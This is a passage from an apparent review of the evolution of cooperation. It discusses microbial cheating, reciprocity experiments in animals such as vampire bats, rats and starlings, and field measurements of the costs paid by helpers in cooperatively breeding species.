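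Exploitation may be difficult in other bacteria. Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*, repeated several of the classic *Pseudomonas* experiments in another bacterium that infects the lungs. *B. cenocepacia* releases two siderophores, ornibactin and pyochelin. Mutants that made neither could not exploit ornibactin. The cell switches on the genes for making ornibactin and its receptor as a single unit, so a mutation that disrupts production also leaves the cell with too few receptors. *P. aeruginosa* controls pyoverdine production separately from the pyoverdine receptor, so mutants that don't make pyoverdine keep their receptors.

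Pyochelin mutants could cheat, but they did better than producers only when they were already common. This is the reverse of the pattern in *Pseudomonas* and yeast, and it would make it hard for a new cheat to spread from a single cell. Sathe and colleagues found this effect by testing seven starting mixtures, from 1% mutants to 99%. An experiment that began only with equal numbers of both types might miss it.

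The growth media also limit what these experiments can show. Researchers add chemicals that bind iron so that the bacteria need siderophores, and they supply carbon and nitrogen in amounts that suit the experiment. Making pyoverdine can reduce growth by 14% or not at all, depending on which nutrient runs short, so the effect measured in a flask is a poor guide to the effect in a lung or a pond unless we also know what limits growth there. Sexton and Schuster predict that in the sea, making siderophores like pyoverdine should reduce growth more in warm surface waters, where nitrogen is often scarce, than in places where currents bring up other nutrients and iron becomes the limit.

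It is uncertain whether the yeast cheats used in the laboratory have wild counterparts. MacLean and colleagues describe wild strains as varying in their ability to make invertase. But in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them made the enzyme. The only unusual strains came from nectar, which is rich in sucrose. They had three extra invertase genes and made more of the enzyme, which suggests that sucrose supply may explain the natural variation better than cheating does.

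## Experiments on reciprocity in animals

Bacteria and yeasts can protect a shared good by growing among relatives or by keeping part of it for themselves. An animal that gives food to an unrelated companion has neither protection, so its main safeguard is reciprocity. In models, reciprocity benefits the giver if partners meet often enough and the memory it requires takes little energy. Experiments can test whether animals keep track of who helped them, and whether they stop helping those that give nothing back.

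*Why be nice?* (Stevens and Hauser, 2004) summarises the conditions for reciprocity that Trivers set out in his 1971 paper. Helping must take little from the giver and benefit the recipient a lot, the same animals must have repeated chances to help each other, and they must be able to detect cheats. Although many social animals spend years with the same companions, Stevens and Hauser concluded that reciprocity is rare or absent among unrelated animals because it demands more of the mind than most species can manage. If so, the obstacle is the energy a more capable brain would need. Selection could improve an animal's memory, but the extra brain tissue would use energy that could have gone into offspring.

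### Patience, counting and memory

A reciprocator gives something up now for a return later, so it needs patience. Psychologists measure patience by letting an animal choose between a small reward at once and a larger one after a delay. A simple formula describes the results:

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*)

Here *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay, and *V* is what the reward is worth to the animal now. The rate *k* sets how steeply the value falls with delay. For pigeons *k* is 0.67 per second, so a reward 10 seconds away keeps 1/(1 + 6.7) of its value, or about 13%.

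| | Rate (*k*) | Value kept | Longest delay at which a return of 3 outweighs a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pigeon** | 0.67 per second | 13% after 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| **Rat** | 0.17 per second | 37% after 10 seconds | 12 seconds |
| **Human** | 0.014 per month | 88% after 10 months | 12 years |

The last column applies the formula to a favour in which the helper gives up 1 unit and later gets back 3. The discounted return falls to 1 when *kD* reaches 2, which takes about 12 seconds for a rat. A rat that weighed favours this way would help only a partner that repaid it almost at once.

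The comparison between species is only rough, because the animals were waiting for food and the humans for money. Patience also depends on the task. Stevens and Hauser note that blue jays strongly prefer immediate rewards in the laboratory, yet in autumn they store acorns instead of eating every one they find. A rate measured with food pellets may therefore be a poor predictor of how long an animal will wait for a companion to return a favour.

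Stevens and Hauser also argue that a reciprocator has to count what it gives and receives. An animal that gives four apples and accepts one in return is losing, and selection should eliminate such animals. Rats that must press a key four times for food usually get it right, but when the number is 24 they press anywhere from 20 to 30 times. Rhesus monkeys reliably choose the larger of two very small amounts of food, but with more than four items they have trouble unless the difference is large. Memory also limits reciprocity, because it fades with time and each new partner adds more favours to remember.

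### Experiments with controlled partners

Field reports of reciprocity rarely establish what the animals gave up by helping or why they helped. Stevens and Hauser therefore rely more on two laboratory experiments in which researchers controlled one partner's behavior.

David Stephens and his colleagues had pairs of blue jays play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each bird chose to cooperate or refuse by landing on one of two perches, and the choices of both birds determined how many food pellets each received. One bird was a stooge that either always refused or copied the other's last choice. In some games the pellets arrived after every round. In others they built up in a transparent tube, where the jay could see them but couldn't eat them until several rounds had passed. The jays cooperated consistently only when the pellets built up and the stooge copied them.

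The jays' behavior is good evidence that impatience can prevent cooperation, because they cooperated once refusing no longer brought food sooner. It is weaker evidence about reciprocity, because the jays showed no sign of using tit-for-tat themselves, and a bird could learn which perch produced more pellets in the long run while ignoring its partner.

Hauser and colleagues tested unrelated pairs of cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. The two monkeys took turns with a tool that, when pulled, gave food to the partner and none to the monkey pulling it. Some partners always pulled and others never did. The tamarins pulled much more often for the partners that always pulled, which neither kinship nor indiscriminate generosity explains. But they pulled less than half the time, and they gave less food as each game went on.

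Later work makes the tamarin result less secure. Berra (2014), in *An evolutionary Ockham's razor to reciprocity*, cites experiments on cotton-top tamarins and chimpanzees that found no evidence that one animal's help depended on the other's. Berra suggests that the researchers were looking for an immediate exchange, whereas the animals balance favours over much longer periods.

### Partners that can leave

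Hammerstein (2003), in *Why Is Reciprocity So Rare in Social Animals?*, agrees that mental limits restrict reciprocity, but he also argues that the models make it look too easy. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither player can end the partnership, as if they were attached by what Hammerstein calls "magic glue". A real animal can often accept help, leave, and find another animal to exploit.

Hammerstein's main example is the black hamlet, a reef fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Eggs are the scarcer resource, so a fish would gain by fertilising the eggs of several partners. Instead, two hamlets spend the late afternoon taking turns releasing a small batch of eggs for the other to fertilise. The biologist Eric Fischer interpreted this as tit-for-tat. Hammerstein points out that a fish is tempted to cheat only because it can leave. If the two had to stay together, neither would have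 any reason to cheat, since each needs the other to fertilise its remaining eggs before dark.

Releasing the eggs in batches makes deserting a partner less attractive. Suppose each fish has 100 eggs. If one released all of them at once, its partner could fertilise them and take its own 100 to a third fish. If they exchange 20 at a time, a deserter gains at most 20 and must then find a new partner before nightfall. Hammerstein and the economist James Friedman modelled the exchange with Fischer's data and concluded that a fish would not benefit from deserting.

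Impala use a similar method to remove ticks. An impala can comb most of its own body with its teeth but cannot reach its head and neck, so two animals groom each other in short alternating bouts. Each gives about as much grooming as it receives, and the partners are often unrelated. An impala can easily find another partner in a herd, but the animal that starts a new exchange has to groom first, which discourages switching.

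Neither the fish nor the antelope needs much memory to reciprocate. An animal that gives up on any activity that stops bringing results will also give up on a partner that stops returning favours. Hammerstein compares this to a driver leaving a broken petrol pump, which requires no special ability to detect cheats. If he is right, the mechanisms for quick exchanges can use little energy, and the main obstacle to reciprocity is exploitation by partners that can leave.

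Hammerstein expected reciprocity to be mostly confined to quick exchanges, because animals learn poorly when there is a long gap between an action and its consequence. If we feel ill after a meal, for example, we blame the fish we have just eaten, not last week's steak. At the time, he found surprisingly few examples of reciprocity of any kind outside primates. Several later studies, however, have found animals returning favours after days or even months.

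### Judging a partner's intentions

In models of reciprocity, a failure to help is always a refusal, but a real animal may fail to help because it is cheating, because it has nothing to give, or because it did not notice that anyone needed help. Hammerstein calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the attribution problem. If animals punished every failure, many good partnerships would end, but excusing every failure would protect cheats.

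*Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* (2010) argues that reciprocity is rarer than help among kin mainly because suitable partners are harder to find. Relatives are fairly easy to identify, since a mother is present at the birth of her young and siblings grow up together. An intention to cooperate is much harder to detect, and free-riders gain by faking it.

The argument is plausible, but it may overstate what animals need to know. An animal can respond to what a partner did last time without knowing why, as an impala presumably does. It may also have good evidence of a partner's needs. *The smell of hunger* reports that Norway rats give more help to hungry partners, apparently judging by a smell that is probably hard to fake. Using this smell makes a rat less likely to waste help on a partner that has already eaten, though the rat cannot tell from it whether the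 partner will repay the help.

### Simpler ways to return a favour

Stevens and Hauser's argument applies most strongly to animals that keep track of the help they give and receive. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, call such tracking calculated reciprocity and describe several simpler mechanisms. Plants and the fungi on their roots exchange nutrients by a fixed response, without memory. An animal can form a good or bad impression of a partner at each meeting and act on the latest one. It can also become attached to partners that help it over months or years, and then help them. Berra calls this emotional bookkeeping.

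Evidence from humans helps test whether reciprocity requires calculation. Schweinfurth and Call note that people asked to keep track of ten partners in an experiment make mistakes more than 20% of the time. In one set of models, an error rate of 2% makes reciprocity unlikely to evolve in groups of four, yet early human groups had more than 30 members. Either people find ways to make the task easier, or much of their reciprocity depends on something other than exact records. Trivers suggested that sympathy, gratitude, guilt and trust guide human reciprocity.

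Field observations also suggest that primates reciprocate slowly. Berra describes Japanese macaques that mostly groomed and supported the companions that had groomed and supported them most. But over a year, researchers never saw related macaques support each other immediately after grooming. An analysis of 48 groups from 22 primate species found that females gave more grooming to those that groomed them more, even after allowing for kinship.

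If ordinary learning and attachment are enough for reciprocity, an animal needs few extra abilities to reciprocate. But a long-term balance between help given and received is weak evidence of reciprocity. Two monkeys might groom each other because they are close in age or rank, without either responding to how much the other gives. In an experiment that Schweinfurth and Call describe, capuchin monkeys with a choice of partners were more likely to let a companion they had bonded with take their food than one that had just given them some. This result is equally consistent with emotional bookkeeping and simple preference. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change how much one partner gives and see whether the other responds.

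### Rats with four partners

Kettler, Schweinfurth and Taborsky (2021), in *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners*, tested direct reciprocity in female Norway rats. A rat could pull a stick to move a tray that delivered an oat flake to the rat in the next compartment but nothing to itself. Over four days, each of 24 test rats met four unrelated strangers, one a day for seven minutes. In one version of the experiment, the first three partners provided food and the fourth did not, and in the other, only the fourth did. On the fifth day, the test rat could feed one of the four. Each rat went through both versions, so it met one former helper and one former non-helper after the same delay.

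Of the 24 rats, 21 gave more food to the helper. The median time to the first pull was about 7 seconds for the helper and 107 seconds for the non-helper. The rats' behaviour did not clearly depend on whether they had met that partner one day or four days earlier, or on how the most recent partner had behaved. By the discounting formula, a reward a day away should keep less than 0.01% of its value for a rat, so the rats cannot have been weighing future repayment as the formula describes. A remembered impression of each partner would explain their behaviour much better.

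The rats were strangers, so neither kinship nor earlier friendship can explain the result. But the test rats may also have noticed a difference in temperament, because Kettler and colleagues used the rats that had pulled most in training as helpers and those that had pulled least as non-helpers. In a separate experiment that Schweinfurth and Call describe, rats did not repay a partner that had merely been present when they received food. This makes it unlikely that rats help a partner simply because they associate it with food.

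Evidence that rats track how much each partner has given them is weaker. The test rats gave more to partners that had given them more, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.49, and earlier experiments had found no such correlation. Female rats also help strangers after receiving help from another rat, though they give over 20% more to a partner that has helped them directly.

The experiment is better evidence of what rats can do than of what they usually do. The rats had practised taking turns with a cage-mate in 14 sessions, and pulling a stick takes very little effort. Wild colonies can contain more than 150 rats, and remembering that many is much harder than remembering four partners.

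### Rabbitfish that take turns as lookout

Memory matters less for animals that stay with one partner. Brandl and Bellwood (2015), in *Coordinated vigilance provides evidence for direct reciprocity in coral reef fishes*, filmed 59 pairs of rabbitfish from four species on the Great Barrier Reef. While one fish fed with its head in a crevice, the other often hovered above it with its head up, and then they swapped places. The lookout started 95% of apparent escapes, and the feeding fish followed in 94% of cases. Paired fish watched for longer at a time than solitary fish, but they also took more bites in a row and reached deeper into the reef.

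Brandl and Bellwood argue that living in pairs removes most of the mental difficulty of reciprocity, because each fish always deals with the same partner, can see what it is doing, and gets its own turn within moments. Their results are consistent with reciprocity, but they only observed the fish. No one has tested whether a fish refuses to keep watch after its partner has been prevented from doing so.

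A lookout may also gain directly from keeping its partner alive, since a living partner can warn it later. Biologists call this pseudo-reciprocity, because the helper benefits from something the recipient would do anyway, so the recipient has no chance to cheat. Leimar and McNamara similarly question whether reciprocity explains mobbing by pied flycatchers, small songbirds that join their neighbours in harassing predators. Field experiments suggested that the flycatchers favour neighbours that have helped them. But birds that join a mob late run less risk than those that start it, and they also gain if the predator leaves the area. Birds of other species often join too, and reciprocity between species would require surprisingly sophisticated minds.

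### Blood sharing in vampire bats

Vampire bats are the most famous example of reciprocity in animals. A bat dies after about three days without blood, and hungry bats often survive on blood that roost-mates regurgitate for them. *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (Wilkinson, 1984) found that sharing in the wild depended equally and independently on relatedness and on the opportunity for reciprocation.

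The field data contain little sharing between unrelated bats, however. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, report that 70% of the 110 observed cases were mothers feeding their young. Of 21 other cases in which Wilkinson knew how the bats were related and how often they roosted together, only one was between non-relatives. Wilkinson therefore kept nine bats, nearly all unrelated, from two wild populations together and deprived a different one of food each night. On six occasions a hungry bat could have received blood from unrelated bats it had previously fed, and on four it did. That is more than expected by chance, but the sample is very small.

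Hammerstein objected that Wilkinson had not tested whether a bat would stop feeding one that had refused it. The bats might have preferred certain companions, perhaps because of their smell. Wild roosts usually contain relatives, so a bat among strangers might also mistake some of them for kin.

Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, dealt with kinship more convincingly in a larger experiment. They studied a captive colony of related and unrelated bats that had lived together for more than two years, and withheld food from 20 bats in turn on 48 days spread over two years. The best predictor of how much blood a bat gave another was how much it had received from that bat, which was 8.5 times as important as relatedness. About 64% of the pairs that shared were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats ignored kinship. Donors started the sharing more often than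 hungry bats did, so the hungry bats were probably not getting blood by pestering.

This separates reciprocity from kinship but not from a stable mutual preference, because two bats that like each other would also feed each other. The timing of donations gives only slight evidence that bats keep track of past donations. The amount a bat gave correlated weakly (0.28) with what that partner had last given it, and only after the researchers controlled for how much the recipient got from all donors that day.

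Carter (2015), in *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats*, then tried the test that Hammerstein had asked for. He chose seven pairs of females that had shared before and prevented sharing within each pair for a time, though other bats could still feed them. When the partners could share again, their bond seemed unaffected, so the bats were not playing strict tit-for-tat. But four of the pairs were mothers and adult daughters, which have good reason to help each other anyway, and one interruption may matter little in a relationship that has lasted years. The result leaves open whether bats would eventually abandon an unrelated partner that never gave anything.

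Carter argues that disputes like this are partly about how to define reciprocity. Some biologists count any balanced exchange, which makes reciprocity common, while others require animals to plan ahead and calculate the return, which makes it almost absent outside humans. He prefers to ask whether animals adjust their investments according to past or expected returns. Experiments can answer that question, although those on bats have not yet done so clearly.

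The way new partnerships form is better evidence that bats respond to each other. In *Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats*, Carter, Farine and colleagues (2020) introduced unfamiliar females to each other. The bats began by grooming, a much smaller sacrifice than giving blood, and reciprocal grooming increased before the first donation. Few pairs went on to share blood, but the sharing relationships that did form developed reciprocally. Starting with a small favour limits what a bat can lose to a partner that gives nothing, much as releasing eggs in small batches does for a hamlet. It also means that bats acquire new partners slowly. In an earlier trial with five females from sites at least 20 kilometres apart, Carter and Wilkinson saw more grooming after several weeks but no food sharing.

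Female vampire bats feed unrelated roost-mates even when they have relatives in the roost. *Social benefits of non-kin food sharing by female vampire bats* tests whether this gives a bat more potential donors. The researchers deprived 14 females of food before, during and after a period in which their usual donors could not feed them. Schweinfurth and Call report that bats with more ties to unrelated roost-mates received more food when their main partner was away. Feeding unrelated bats is then a kind of insurance for the donor's own survival.

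Carter, Wilkinson and Page (2017), in *Food-sharing vampire bats are more nepotistic under conditions of perceived risk*, placed a hungry bat in a lit cage on the floor, so that donors had to leave the safety of their dark roost to feed it. The donors gave less blood, less often, and favoured relatives more strongly. Hamilton's rule predicts this when the cost of helping rises, and the result suggests that reciprocity between unrelated bats depends on that cost being fairly low.

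### Starlings that exchange help over years

The longest delays in any of these studies come from superb starlings in Kenya. The starlings are cooperative breeders, meaning that birds other than the parents help feed the chicks and defend the nest. Biologists usually assume that breeders don't return this help, because young birds help first and breed later. Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, followed nine groups for 20 years and found that many starlings switch back and forth between breeding and helping.

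The researchers could have observed help in both directions in 528 pairs, and they did in 142. On average, 272 days separated help given from help received. Birds in reciprocating pairs helped each other at 3.4 times the rate of other pairs, or 2.7 times after the researchers allowed for kinship. Help from a particular partner predicted helping better than the total help a bird had received from its group, which is evidence against a rule of helping anyone after receiving help from anyone.

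Helping still increased with kinship, rising 76% as relatedness went from 0 to 0.19, a little below the level between half-siblings. But relatedness within groups is low, and much of the help went to non-relatives even when a bird could have helped kin on the same day. Clear evidence of reciprocity came only from birds that had moved in from other groups. Among males that had stayed in the group where they hatched, the researchers could not separate reciprocity from kinship.

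The study is good evidence that the exchanges are not just help between relatives, but it does not show that receiving help caused a bird to return it. Earl and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if help had gone both ways at any time during the 20 years, so a lasting mutual preference could produce the same pattern. They also could not exclude pseudo-reciprocity, since starlings in larger groups survive and breed better. Females that stay in the group where they hatched never breed there, so the group's breeders cannot return their help at a nest. Yet 55% of the help these females were observed giving went to non-relatives. Reciprocity cannot explain that help, and whatever does may also explain some of the help other starlings exchange.

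The preference for kin was evident after three breeding seasons of the study, but reciprocity became detectable only after 27, or more than 13 years. Most field studies are much shorter. A failure to find reciprocity in another bird species may therefore mean only that the study was too short, particularly if relatives live together and biologists attribute any exchange between them to kinship.

### Why humans differ

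Humans routinely exchange help with unrelated people, and sometimes help strangers they will never meet again. Relatedness and repeated encounters, the conditions for cooperation in simpler models, do not readily explain why humans differ from other apes in this way. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, note that relatedness within hunter-gatherer groups is similar to that in chimpanzee or gorilla groups, and that humans do not encounter each other more repeatedly than these apes do.

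*Coevolution of cooperation, causal cognition and mindreading* describes an experiment on how people look for cheats. Participants read about volunteers who assigned children to schools, then chose which cards to turn over to check whether anyone had broken the rules. They were about 20 percentage points better at choosing the right cards when the volunteers could benefit their own children, about another 20 points better when the volunteers had the information they needed to cheat, and about another 20 when any breach would be deliberate rather than accidental. People evidently consider motive, opportunity and intention when they look for cheats, but the experiment cannot show when or why these abilities evolved.

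Such abilities may be a result of cooperation as well as a condition for it. If a few people gained by exchanging favours, those who judged partners slightly better would have gained more, and better judgement would have made further exchanges safer. On this view, neither had to be complete before the other could start. *Coevolution* extends the argument to language, which is useful to listeners only if they can judge whether a speaker is honest.

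Akdeniz and van Veelen offer a related explanation of the moral sense, taken from the economist Robert Frank. Suppose one person can give another 1 unit of money, which then triples, and the recipient can either keep all 3 units or return 1.5. Once the money has arrived, the recipient gains most by keeping it all. But nobody will give money to a person they expect to keep it, so a recipient who would feel too guilty to keep it all can end up 1.5 units ahead, provided that others can recognise this in advance. Guilt can therefore evolve because it makes a person a more attractive partner, even if the two never meet again.

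Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that humans face this kind of situation more often than other animals because they live by planning ahead and working together. The explanation assumes that people can tell real commitment from pretence, so the difficulty of judging intentions remains. It also makes the contrast with other animals harder to interpret. If language, guilt and skill at judging motives evolved partly through cooperation, other species may lack them not only because the necessary brains use too much energy, but also because those species had less to gain from cooperating with non-relatives.

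## Field measurements of what helpers pay

Wild helpers may spend weeks guarding, warming and feeding young that are not their own, whereas a laboratory rat that pulls a stick to feed its partner gives up very little. Help is altruistic in the strict sense only if the helper ends up with fewer offspring of its own. Field biologists have rarely measured that loss, though they have often measured how much weight helpers lose.

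### What biologists can measure

The simplest way to measure the cost of helping is to weigh the same animals repeatedly. Meerkats, small mongooses that live in groups in southern Africa, will step onto a scale for a little water or boiled egg. Biologists can also estimate how much energy an animal uses, or test its blood for oxidative damage, which by-products of using oxygen cause to fats, proteins and DNA. The most direct method is to follow helpers for years and record how long they live and how many young they produce. In *The cost of helping*, Heinsohn and Legge note that researchers have usually neglected the immediate and future costs of helping, and compare them with those of breeding.

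To interpret a change in a helper's weight, biologists need to know how weight affects breeding. They have some evidence from banded mongooses, an African species in which most adults breed and the whole group cares for the pups. Hodge (2007) reported in *Counting the costs* that females that are heavy for their age have an 80% chance of conceiving, compared with 55% for light ones. If helping moved a female from the heavy group to the light one, she would lose a quarter of a litter on average. Hamilton's rule would then require her help to add more than a quarter of a litter of full siblings, or half a litter of half-siblings. This estimate may overstate the cost, because light females may conceive less often for other reasons, such as illness. If she regained the weight before she next conceived, the cost could be close to zero.

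### Why good condition can hide a cost

Comparing helpers with non-helpers can be misleading because animals in good condition often help more. Suppose one bird weighs 17 grams and another 15, and only the heavier one helps. If it loses a gram by helping, it still weighs more than the other bird at the end of the season. A biologist who weighed the birds only then might conclude that helping does no harm.

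*Assessing the Cost of Helping* (van de Crommenacker, Komdeur and Richardson, 2011) reports on 294 Seychelles warblers caught at various stages of breeding. Each territory has a dominant breeding pair, and some of the other adults there help while others do not. Before nesting, females that later did not help were in worse condition and had more signs of oxidative damage than those that did. Later in the season, non-helpers were in good condition, while helpers and breeders were in poor condition.

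The reversal suggests that helping uses up reserves. But the researchers caught 193 of the 294 birds only once, so they were mostly comparing different birds at different stages. They also found no clear oxidative cost to helpers. Only dominant males, which guard the nest, seemed more susceptible to oxidative stress while caring for it.

### Weight lost and weight not gained

Meerkat helpers take turns staying at the burrow to guard the pups while the rest of the group forages. According to Indiana Public Media, a babysitter eats nothing all day and can lose 1–2% of its body weight, or roughly 7 to 17 grams for a typical adult. Tim Clutton-Brock and his colleagues drew attention to this cost in 1998. In 1994, Robert Heinsohn and Andrew Cockburn had found that young white-winged choughs, Australian birds that breed in groups, also lost weight by helping.

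Such losses can be temporary. Hodge paired each litter's top helper with a mongoose of the same age and sex that helped little. The top helpers were lighter during the first eight weeks after the birth, but Hodge detected no difference over the next four weeks. With only five to eight pairs at each stage, the study could easily have missed a small lasting difference.

If helpers regain the weight they lose, the harm from losing it depends on when they need it. Female banded mongooses usually mate again about ten days after giving birth, so they conceive and carry the next litter while the group is still caring for the last one. Males rarely mate before the age of two, so a young male has plenty of time to regain the weight. Young males do most of the helping, as we would expect from this difference.

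Some female meerkats nurse the dominant female's pups while raising none of their own. In *Low costs of allonursing in meerkats*, MacLeod and Clutton-Brock compared these helpers' weights with those of mothers and of subordinate females that did not nurse.

| | Average weight lost overnight | Change from before nursing to after |
|---|---|---|
| **Dominant mothers** | 59 g | Not compared |
| **Subordinates that nursed** | 32 g | −1 g |
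| **Subordinates that did not nurse** | 30 g | +20 g |

A possible effect of nursing on weight appears only when nurses are compared with other subordinates. The nurses ended the period almost as heavy as they began it, while the others gained 20 grams, about 3% of a nurse's weight. Part of the gap arose because the non-nurses were younger and still growing, but a difference remained after MacLeod and Clutton-Brock allowed for age. The nurses also spent more time foraging, which may have kept them from losing weight.

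Nursing may also be a small burden because the subordinates most likely to nurse have recently lost litters of their own, so they may have milk that would otherwise go to waste. They resemble the bacteria that release rhamnolipids only when they have carbon to spare. An earlier study, *The energetics of lactation in cooperatively breeding meerkats*, found that nurses lost weight, but attributed this to the extra time they spent babysitting.

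Helpers can gain weight while breeders lose it. In *Mass fluctuation in breeding females, males, and helpers of the Florida scrub-jay*, Cucco and Bowman (2018) trained wild jays to land on a scale for bits of peanut, and recorded 932 weights from 31 birds in one spring. Between incubation and the weeks after the young left the nest, breeding females fell from 76.6 to 72.1 grams on average, while helpers rose from 73.7 to 75.8. Cucco and Bowman suggest that helpers may limit their effort to protect their own chances of surviving to breed. But the study included only nine helpers, and it had no non-helpers for comparison, so the helpers might have gained more if they had not helped.

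### Energy spent on help

A helper can spend a lot of energy without losing weight if it eats more or grows more slowly. Taborsky and Grantner (1998), in *Behavioural time-energy budgets of cooperatively breeding Neolamprologus pulcher*, estimated the energy that helping takes in a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika by measuring its metabolic rates during particular activities. Helpers defend the territory, dig sand out of the shelters, and clean and fan the eggs. Bruintjes and Taborsky (2011) report that the energy spent on this work slows the helpers' growth. Slower growth could delay breeding, but researchers would need to know the length of that delay to convert the energy into lost offspring.

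Energy measurements can also show what the recipient gains. *The energetics of lactation* calculates that ten meerkat helpers together save a mother at peak lactation as much energy per day as she uses on one pup, so each helper saves her about a tenth of that amount. This is only part of the benefit, since helpers also guard the pups and later feed them.

### An experiment on sparrow-weavers

Biologists can avoid some of the problems of comparing strong animals with weak ones by randomly choosing which groups raise young. Cram, Blount and Young (2015), in *The oxidative costs of reproduction are group-size dependent*, did this with white-browed sparrow-weavers in the Kalahari, removing the eggs from nine groups and letting eleven others raise their broods. They weighed the birds and took blood samples when the clutch was complete, and again about a month later, when the surviving nestlings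 needed the most food.

In groups of two to four adults, birds that were feeding young ended up lighter and had more oxidative damage to fats in the blood than birds whose eggs the researchers had removed. In groups of five to eight, raising young had no detectable effect on weight or oxidative damage. Two measures of antioxidant protection did not differ between the two sets of birds in groups of any size. Among the birds raising young, however, the more often a bird fed nestlings, the more weight and antioxidant protection it lost.

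The experiment is good evidence that raising young has a physical cost, but weaker evidence about helpers. Cram and colleagues did not catch the breeding females because they feared the females would abandon their eggs. The breeding male was therefore the only bird they could sample in a group of two, and one of three in a group of four, so much of the cost in small groups may have fallen on fathers. The researchers also did not assign group size at random, so small groups may have suffered more because they lived on poorer territories.

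If the effect of group size is real, how much a helper loses depends on how many others share the work. A helper with a pair in its first year together might lose a good deal, while one in a group of eight might lose almost nothing.

### Helpers adjust their effort

Southern pied babblers, another Kalahari bird, help less in hot weather. Bourne, Ridley and Cunningham (2023), in *Helpers don’t help when it’s hot in a cooperatively breeding bird*, recorded which birds incubated the eggs at 35 nests on 46 days. Breeders incubated for an average of 251 minutes a day and helpers for 104. When the temperature rose above 35.5°C, helpers incubated less, while breeders tended to continue. In groups with four helpers, at least one did not incubate on two-thirds of the days.

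Relatedness alone cannot explain this difference when helpers are full siblings of the chicks, because they are as closely related to the chicks as the parents are. Bourne and colleagues suggest that helpers protect their own condition because they may breed more successfully later. Heat also reduces the benefit of incubating, since eggs are half as likely to hatch above about 35°C. Helpers may therefore be responding both to greater harm to their condition and to a lower chance that their effort will produce a chick.

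Bell, Cant and colleagues (2014), in *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats*, gave contraceptive injections to subordinate female meerkats in six groups and salt water to those in six others, and swapped the treatments the following year. Subordinates on contraceptives gave the pups more food. In the untreated groups, females gave less food when they were pregnant. Both results support the idea that helping competes with breeding for the same resources. But the dominant females also drove out fewer of the treated subordinates, which may have left the subordinates with more energy for helping.

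Food supply also affects helping. When Hodge gave some banded mongooses about 100 grams of dried fish before they went foraging, the males gave pups a larger share of the food they found. Most of the females fed no pups with or without the extra fish.

Helpers may also make up later for a period of hard work. Russell, Sharpe and colleagues (2003), in *Cost minimization by helpers in cooperative vertebrates*, found that meerkats that had helped heavily foraged more in the following non-breeding period and helped less with the next litter. MacLeod and Clutton-Brock point out that the drop in helping may be partly a statistical effect. An animal that helps unusually hard in one season will probably be closer to average in the next, whether or not it is tired.

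A small average weight loss among helpers is therefore hard to interpret. If animals help mainly when they have energy to spare, we can learn little from their weights about how much the same help would harm an animal in poor condition or in a bad year.

### From lost weight to lost offspring

A few studies have found lasting harm to helpers. MacLeod and Clutton-Brock cite work on pied kingfishers in which birds that worked hard at guarding nests and feeding young survived less well and were less likely to find a mate later. Hodge cites lower survival among generous helpers in stripe-backed wrens, and smaller adult size in meerkats that gave a lot of care in their first two years.

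Being lighter could greatly reduce how many young a female meerkat has, because heavier females are more likely to become dominant and the dominant pair produces over 80% of the group's young. If losing a few grams kept a female from becoming dominant, it could therefore matter more than a much larger loss that she regained within weeks.

In these long-term studies, animals were not randomly assigned to help more or less, so the findings could understate or overstate the cost of helping. If strong animals help more, their better survival will hide some of the cost. If animals with poor breeding prospects help more because they have less to lose, their poor later breeding will look like a cost of helping. An experiment that changed how much animals helped and then followed them for life could separate the effects of helping from these existing differences.

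Some recent work measures long-term effects on the young instead. *Cooperative care slows offspring telomere attrition and buffers growth against variable rainfall* (2026) found that in a Kalahari bird, help from other group members slowed the loss of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, in the young. This may be a lasting benefit to the young, but it does not show what the helpers lost.

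The lifetime cost of helping is also easy to confuse with the cost of staying at home. *The evolution of cooperative breeding in family groups* (2025) notes that, in early studies of birds, raising younger relatives sometimes made up for part of what helpers lost by delaying their own breeding. But a bird may delay breeding because it has nowhere to breed. Suitable territories are scarce on the Seychelles warblers' island, and a helper would not gain one if it stopped helping. The cost of its help is how much worse it does by staying and helping than by staying without helping.

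In a 2022 paper listed by the Kalahari Research Centre, Maag and colleagues report that subordinate meerkats that disperse survive less well but have more opportunities to breed. Comparing helpers only with animals that have established themselves elsewhere would therefore exaggerate what helpers give up, because it would leave out those that died trying.

### When help repays the helper

A young animal may stay in its group for safety. *Extreme reproductive skew in cooperatively-breeding birds* suggests that some subordinates mainly need a refuge while they improve their condition or learn to forage. This makes their help less altruistic only if they have to help in order to stay. Suppose helping reduces an animal's lifetime offspring by 0.3, while being driven out would reduce them by 1. If the breeders expel any animal that does not help, helping leaves it 0.7 offspring better off, and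 the help is mutually beneficial. If they would let it stay anyway, its safety is not a return on helping, and helping leaves it 0.3 offspring worse off.

Biologists call help given in exchange for living in a territory "pay to stay". This plausibly explains why larger *Neolamprologus pulcher* helpers help. Bruintjes (2008) notes that these helpers are usually unrelated to the breeding pair, because predators kill many breeders and the helpers remain when new ones take over. They therefore gain little through kin selection. Smaller helpers may gain more. Taborsky (1984) found that females with helpers laid larger clutches, which gave the helpers more siblings, and considered the chance of taking over the territory a minor benefit.

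Dominant female meerkats don't appear to force others to help. Santema and Clutton-Brock (2012), in *Dominant female meerkats do not use aggression to elevate work rates*, played recordings of begging pups to ten groups. The dominant females became no more aggressive towards their helpers, but gave pups more food themselves. Santema and Clutton-Brock attribute helping to both benefits to kin and the advantages of living in a larger group.

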